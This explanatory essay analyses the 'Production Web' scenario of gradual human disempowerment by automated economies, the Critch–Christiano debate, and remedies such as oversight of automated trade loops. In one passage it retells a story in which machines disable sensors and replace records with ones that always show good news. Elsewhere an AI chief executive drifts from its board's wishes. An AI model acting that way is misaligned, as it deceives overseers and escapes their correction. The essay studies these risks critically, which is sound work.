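M = [(1−β) · a^θ · L^ρ + β · Λ^ρ]^(1/ρ)

M combines human and artificial labor. β is the automated share of tasks, and a^θ measures how much AI helps people with the remaining tasks. A higher ρ means artificial labor can replace human labor more easily. α is the share of income that goes to physical capital.

Edhan and Hellman assume competitive markets and a fixed saving rate for each source of income. They also take as given how fast automation has to advance. "Breakaway" occurs when the surplus B is at least zero:

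B = saving from capital income + saving from artificial-labor income − cost of continuing automation

That cost includes maintaining the existing system and automating more tasks. In the invented figures below, capital receives 40 percent of income, the owners of capital and artificial labor save 30 percent of their income, and continuing automation costs 23.

| | Start | Artificial labor takes a larger share | Same shares, lower output |
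|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| Capital income | 40 | 40 | 38 |
| Artificial-labor income | 30 | 42 | 39.9 |
| Human labor income | 30 | 18 | 17.1 |
| Saving without workers | 21 | 24.6 | 23.4 |
| Surplus B | −2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |

At first, automation can continue only if workers contribute some of their savings, but once artificial labor receives a larger share of income, automation can continue without those savings. The last column illustrates the paper's finding that further automation can support breakaway even if it lowers total output. This requires the shift in income to raise saving by enough to cover both the lost output and any increase in costs.

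Breakaway can end if costs later rise faster than saving, and it doesn't have to make workers poorer. In the model, adding artificial labor raises total labor income if ρ is below 1−α and lowers it if ρ is above. The threshold is 0.6 when capital receives 40 percent of income. As automation nears completion, total labor income can shrink toward zero while average pay in the few remaining human jobs rises.

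This supports one part of the Production Web, that automation could become financially independent of workers even while people still do some of the work. But the model doesn't show that such an economy would harm anyone. It doesn't include farmland or drinking water that could be depleted, or a preference for automated trading partners. Human customers also remain. In the middle column, the owners of capital and artificial labor save 24.6 of their 82 and have 57.4 left to spend. Edhan and Hellman acknowledge that analyzing welfare would require further assumptions about preferences and distribution.

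### How far the early steps had gone by late 2026

Between 17 and 20 percent of US businesses used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that the share had reached 25 percent by December 2026 and was above 60 percent among computing and publishing firms. Larger companies adopt AI more often. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18 percent of firms used AI last winter, but that those firms accounted for 32 percent of employment.

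These surveys count any use of AI in a business function, so a company that drafts advertisements with a chatbot counts the same as one that lets software run a department. That makes the figures weak evidence about automated management. The experiment described earlier, in which one AI agent managed eight AI coders, is better evidence that AI can do the work. It showed that AI could fill both the manager's and the engineers' roles on a small project, though the teams often neglected safety.

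Job losses have not followed the story's pattern so far. Lichtenberg reported that Goldman Sachs economists had counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. A separate count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas fell from a record 38,579 announced cuts in May 2026 to 1,265 in October. Neither count includes jobs that companies left unfilled. Goldman also estimated that construction employment linked to data centers had risen 319,000 above its normal trend since 2022. For now, AI is creating work for people in construction, which is one of the industries in Critch and Russell's closed loop.

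Robots are spreading steadily, but more slowly than in the story. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, up 9 percent in a year. At that rate the number would double in about eight years, although newer robots may be able to do more. China installed 354,000 robots in 2025, or 59 percent of the world total, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). About 72 percent of those went to the electronics, automotive, and metal and machinery industries. Factories are thus much further along than construction or freight, and a closed loop would need all three.

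These figures don't measure how often automated companies buy from one another without a person approving the deal. Surveys that count AI users one company at a time could miss an emerging loop of such purchases even if adoption were high. In 2023 Critch and Russell called for institutions that would watch for self-contained production webs and assess whether people could still shut down or redirect "the algorithmic economy".

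## Would companies with obedient AI still end up there, and what could prevent it?

The companies in the Production Web have human shareholders and boards, who presumably want to survive. If each company's AI did what its owners wanted, the story's ending would be hard to explain. Single-single alignment means getting one AI system to do what one person or institution wants. In 2021, in the comments under *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued over whether it would be enough to prevent that ending.

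### Where would an aligned company go wrong?

Christiano accepted that aligned companies would automate fully, trade with one another and produce about as efficiently as they could. But efficient production does not determine who gets the proceeds. He asked Critch to identify the decision in which an aligned company uses its resources against its shareholders. He argued that an aligned AI chief executive that foresaw trouble would explain it to the board, and that if food or oxygen ran short, aligned AI would put as much effort into securing them as into building factories.

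Critch replied that boards would give up the conversations in which such warnings could happen. At first the AI chief executive checks in regularly, and the board corrects its course. Then the board finds that these meetings slow the company down and tells the AI to act without them. The AI may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach a deal.

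This is a bargaining failure, in which parties get an outcome they all dislike because they could not agree on a better one. The table below uses invented figures to show the first company's profit, depending on whether each of two companies keeps its check-ins.

| | Rival keeps check-ins | Rival drops check-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps check-ins | 10 | 5 |
| Company drops check-ins | 12 | 7 |

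Whatever the rival does, the company earns 2 more by dropping its check-ins. The rival faces the same choice, so both drop them and earn 7, although both would prefer 10.

Christiano agreed that aligned AI would not automatically be good at bargaining. But he called an AI that keeps its board happy while drifting from what the board really wants "a paradigm example of being misaligned". The disagreement is partly about words, since Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and Christiano asks whether the system is trying to help. Another commenter suggested the more useful test of how much effort it takes to check on the AI and correct it. If a small team can correct it in a couple of days, the AI was only slightly misaligned and competition caused most of the harm. If correcting it takes a large fraction of the effort spent training it, the technical problem was never solved.

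An obedient AI can also do harm because its owners gave it the wrong goal. One commenter pointed out that a company can raise its share price by poisoning the place where its shareholders live, or by ruining a competitor whose shares they also own. An AI told to maximize the share price would do both if doing so raised it.

A week after Critch's post, Christiano published a disaster story with a similar plot, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021). In it, automated factories mostly supply other automated factories, and people judge the machines by results because they no longer understand the work. People add more and more sensors and auditors to catch problems. Eventually machines disable the sensors and replace the records with ones that always show good news.

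Christiano said that every machine in this story is misaligned, because each tries to make things look good to people whether or not they are. Critch's diagnosis of failed coordination also applies, because for a long time people could still shut the system down, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant. Both stories become much less likely if either alignment or coordination goes well, so we can't use them to decide which is better to work on.

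### Do small errors add up?

Critch warned against treating an almost perfectly aligned AI as if it were perfectly aligned. He noted that 1 multiplied by itself any number of times is still 1, but 0.9999 raised to the millionth power is not. The result is about 4 × 10^−44, which is effectively zero.

The calculation assumes that every decision loses a ten-thousandth of the remaining alignment, always in the same direction, and that nobody repairs the loss. If a check-in after every 1,000 decisions fully restored the AI's alignment, it would never fall below 0.9999^1000, or about 90 percent. If each check-in repaired only half the damage, alignment would settle into a range between 83 and 91 percent.

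The argument depends on how many decisions the AI makes between check-ins. If a board keeps meeting once a quarter while its AI goes from 1,000 to 10,000 decisions in that time, alignment just before each meeting would drop from 90 to 37 percent, even if every meeting fully restored it. Critch's argument about compounding errors therefore relies on his story about boards and speed, and can't independently support it. Errors also may not compound this way, since some cancel out and a well-designed AI might detect its own drift.

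### How fast would companies that serve people fall behind?

Critch's argument rested on the claim that organizations that pursue only more resources tend to outcompete those that also pursue something else, such as good relationships between parents and children. Christiano thought this effect was real but very slow. In his example, the average savings rate in the economy is 99 percent and one person saves only 95 percent. He estimated that this person's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold.

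The fall is smaller if wealth grows in proportion to saving. The person's wealth then grows 0.95/0.99, or about 96 percent, as fast as the economy, and the part of the original share that remains is

10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.69

That is a loss of 31 percent. Larger gaps in growth have much larger effects:

| Growth rate compared with the whole economy | Part of original share left after 10,000-fold growth |
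|---|---|
| 96% (Christiano's saver) | 69% |
| 90% | 40% |
| 75% | 10% |
| 50% | 1% |

Christiano is right if serving people only means spending a few percent of income on them. If it also means waiting for people to approve decisions, the gap in growth between companies that serve people and those that don't could be far wider, and the companies that serve people could become marginal. A trading firm might lose most of its business to slow approval, while a mining company might lose very little. The answer therefore depends on the size of the growth gap, which neither man estimated from data.

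In the last row of the table, the group has a small share of the economy, but its wealth is 100 times what it was at the start. Its members could buy more manufactured goods than ever, but less of what is in fixed supply. If farmland went to buyers in proportion to their wealth, they could afford only a hundredth of the land they once had. Taxes could prevent this, and Christiano noted that they typically move much more money from high savers to low savers than his example requires.

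When pressed on where the advantage comes from, Critch imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. A subculture in one of them cares only about efficient business and makes that culture more productive. The other culture falls behind and develops a similar subculture. Each step is too small to alarm regulators, and the two subcultures cooperate with each other better than the larger cultures do.

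Christiano doubted the last step. An American manufacturer that gave its methods to a Chinese competitor would lose money, and competition would eliminate it. Critch answered that automated companies negotiate well, so two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. They might, but companies that serve people could use the same software to make the same deals. Greater speed is the only advantage in Critch's account that companies serving people would find hard to copy.

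Another commenter thought governments would step in, because a handful of powers control a large part of the world economy and are willing to invade small countries for much weaker reasons than the prospect of extinction. If their AI advisers were honest, the leaders of these powers would learn that they were about to die along with everyone else, and there would be few enough of them to make a deal. Critch put the chance of a race to the bottom between cultures that ends in human extinction this century at 10 percent or more, and the chance of a takeover by a single system at about 3 percent at most.

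### Owners who would accept extinction

By October 2024 Critch was far more pessimistic. He estimated a 35 percent chance that people would lose control of one of the first AI systems with general human-level ability and go extinct as a result. He put another 50 percent on extinction through what he called industrial dehumanization, the gradual automation of enough industries to sustain an economy without humans. That leaves a 15 percent chance of survival. If humanity escaped the first danger, its chance of dying out from the second would be 50/65, or about 77 percent.

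Critch's reason was also new. He expected 1 to 10 percent of people to accept machines as humanity's successors even if humans died out within their lifetimes, an attitude he called successionism. If a company's owners held this view, AI that obeyed them perfectly would help them build an economy without people. This answers Christiano's question about shareholders, since the company would be serving shareholders who accept that outcome.

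In the 2021 version of the story nobody wanted the outcome, but in the 2024 version some of the people responsible foresee it and accept it, which sounds like TASRA's Type 4, willful indifference. The decision tree would still classify the harm as Type 1 if no unified group created the technology.

Critch guessed, from conversations with hundreds of colleagues, that up to 10 percent of AI developers hold successionist views. Even if that is right, they would also need capital. If a group started with 5 percent of the world's wealth and its growth rate was 10 percent higher than everyone else's, it would still hold less than 10 percent by the time everyone else's wealth had grown 1,000-fold. At twice the growth rate, it would hold 98 percent. The argument therefore depends on a large growth gap, as the 2021 version did.

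One reader objected that technology capable of replacing the whole economy would offer quicker ways to kill everyone, deliberately or by accident, so slow displacement would rarely be the cause of extinction. Critch replied that he had counted extinctions from loss of control separately and that his second category could run until 2050. Another reader observed that people who strongly oppose extinction hold most economic and political power. In this reader's view, the difficulty is getting them to agree that the danger is real and on how to respond, and AI could help with both.

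### Institutions that no longer need people

Another reply to Christiano is that obedient AI will mostly obey institutions, whose interests can drift away from those of the people they serve. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures now serve people fairly well because people deliberately steer them, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these institutions need people to function. In the United States, for example, about 60 percent of national income pays for labor, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of GDP.

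AI could remove governments' dependence on their citizens. A government that gets its revenue from taxes on AI companies needs fewer educated workers, and one with automated police and soldiers needn't worry that they will refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live on oil revenue and tend to be less accountable to their citizens. The comparison is better evidence that governments would become less accountable than that humans would go extinct. Rentier states often spend heavily to keep people loyal, and Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil, has remained one.

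The paper's most useful addition to the Production Web is its explanation of why one institution may fail to correct another. Suppose people lose their wages and the state supports them by taxing automated companies. This would solve the problem in Story 1b, where people have little left to spend, but they would then depend on a state that no longer needs them. The companies could also use their profits to lobby for lower taxes.

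One critic, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, guesses that this kind of catastrophe is a tenth as likely as one caused by misaligned AI or by a few people seizing extreme power. The critic also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad, because humans are often selfish and incompetent, and aligned AI might manage hard problems better, giving people more effective control. People might also be able to handle such problems as they come up.

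The last point is weaker than it looks if the power to respond is the first thing people lose. The point about handing over decisions is stronger, but it assumes that the AI is aligned with people in general. A ministry's AI could follow every instruction from the ministry and still help it ignore the public.

Commenting on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of the paper's authors said that important collective action problems might remain unsolved even if everyone had a loyal AI representative. The author's example is an arms race between neighboring governments that each have a superb AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to it, or they might race to make binding threats first. The author thinks the crux is whether such problems get easier or harder when everyone becomes smarter together.

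There is little direct evidence on this. In the experiment with teams of AI agents described earlier, greater capability did not reliably help, even though the agents shared a goal. Diplomats for rival governments would have a harder job and more to gain from bluffing.

### What could prevent it

Christiano's preferred remedy is better alignment. In the table of profits above, companies drop their check-ins because that earns them 2 more. If AI needed so little correction that check-ins took almost no time, most of that advantage would disappear. A commenter added that aligned AI could then help design the cooperative AI that Critch wanted. Critch agreed that making alignment easier would make the tradeoff less tempting. But he thought technology companies would pay for alignment anyway, because they want products that follow instructions. He therefore thought one more researcher could achieve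 more by working on cooperation.

Critch proposed bargaining instead. If a contract or a regulator imposed a penalty of more than 2 for dropping check-ins, both companies in the table would keep them. Critch hoped technical work could help with such agreements. He gave the example of smart contracts, which are programs that carry out a deal automatically and let each side see what the other has committed to. He noted that antitrust law is an obstacle because it restricts agreements between competitors. Christiano was skeptical of much of the technical work Critch favored and thought it more valuable to study how existing institutions coordinate. Critch agreed that such research is valuable but thought Christiano underrated what technical work could add to it.

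Critch and Russell moved the emphasis to government. They divided the task into a regulatory problem, an oversight problem and a technical problem.

- Regulators would classify and test algorithms much as they do food and drugs. One way to start would be a standard diagram language for describing what an algorithm does and how people interact with it.
- The institutions that watch for production webs would need a view of how algorithms interact across the whole world.
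- Researchers would combine control theory, economics, law and other fields into a discipline that could interpret what those institutions saw.

Critch and Russell also suggested that companies report how they use computing and communications resources, as they already report their finances. They cited testimony from April 2023 by Jason Matheny, head of the research organization RAND, who wanted companies to report computing clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips.

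Governments have tried parts of this. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk, which resembles the proposal to classify algorithms. Under the Act, a general-purpose model is also presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and since August 2025 developers of such models have had to notify the European Commission.

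Neither measure had companies report which of their trading partners are automated, and an overseer would need that information to find a closed loop. Suppose a steelmaker spends 80 cents of every dollar it earns on ore from one mine, the mine spends the same share on robots, and the robot maker spends the same share on the steelmaker's steel. About 51 cents of each dollar then comes back to the steelmaker. If that figure rose toward a dollar, the loop would be closing. An auditor who examined only one of the companies would see a healthy business with a large supplier and would miss the loop.

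Finance has a partial model for this kind of oversight. After the flash crash, the US Securities and Exchange Commission required exchanges to build a consolidated audit trail, which records orders across the country's stock and options markets and lets regulators reconstruct how trades by many firms combined. A version for the Production Web would have to cover contracts for ore, land and freight in many countries, and companies often keep such contracts secret. Critch and Russell left open who should see the data, but mentioned the public, government agencies, an international organization and a professional standards body. They also warned that rules adopted in only a few places may change where harmful algorithms run without reducing their number.

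In 2024 Critch worked on strengthening industries that serve people and are of no use to machines, such as healthcare, agriculture and education. He wants powerful companies to have a commercial reason to keep humans alive and to lobby for them. He helped start a company that uses AI to collect patients' medical records and help patients prepare for doctor's appointments. One reader asked how people could keep political influence without economic or military power. Critch replied that they couldn't, and would have to hold on to some power from the start.

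The plan doesn't cover how customers would pay. A hospital chain has a reason to keep people alive only while someone pays for their treatment, so people would still need wages, shares or public support. If healthcare grew half as fast as the machine economy, it would shrink relative to that economy, as in the last row of the growth table, and its lobbyists would be competing with far richer ones.
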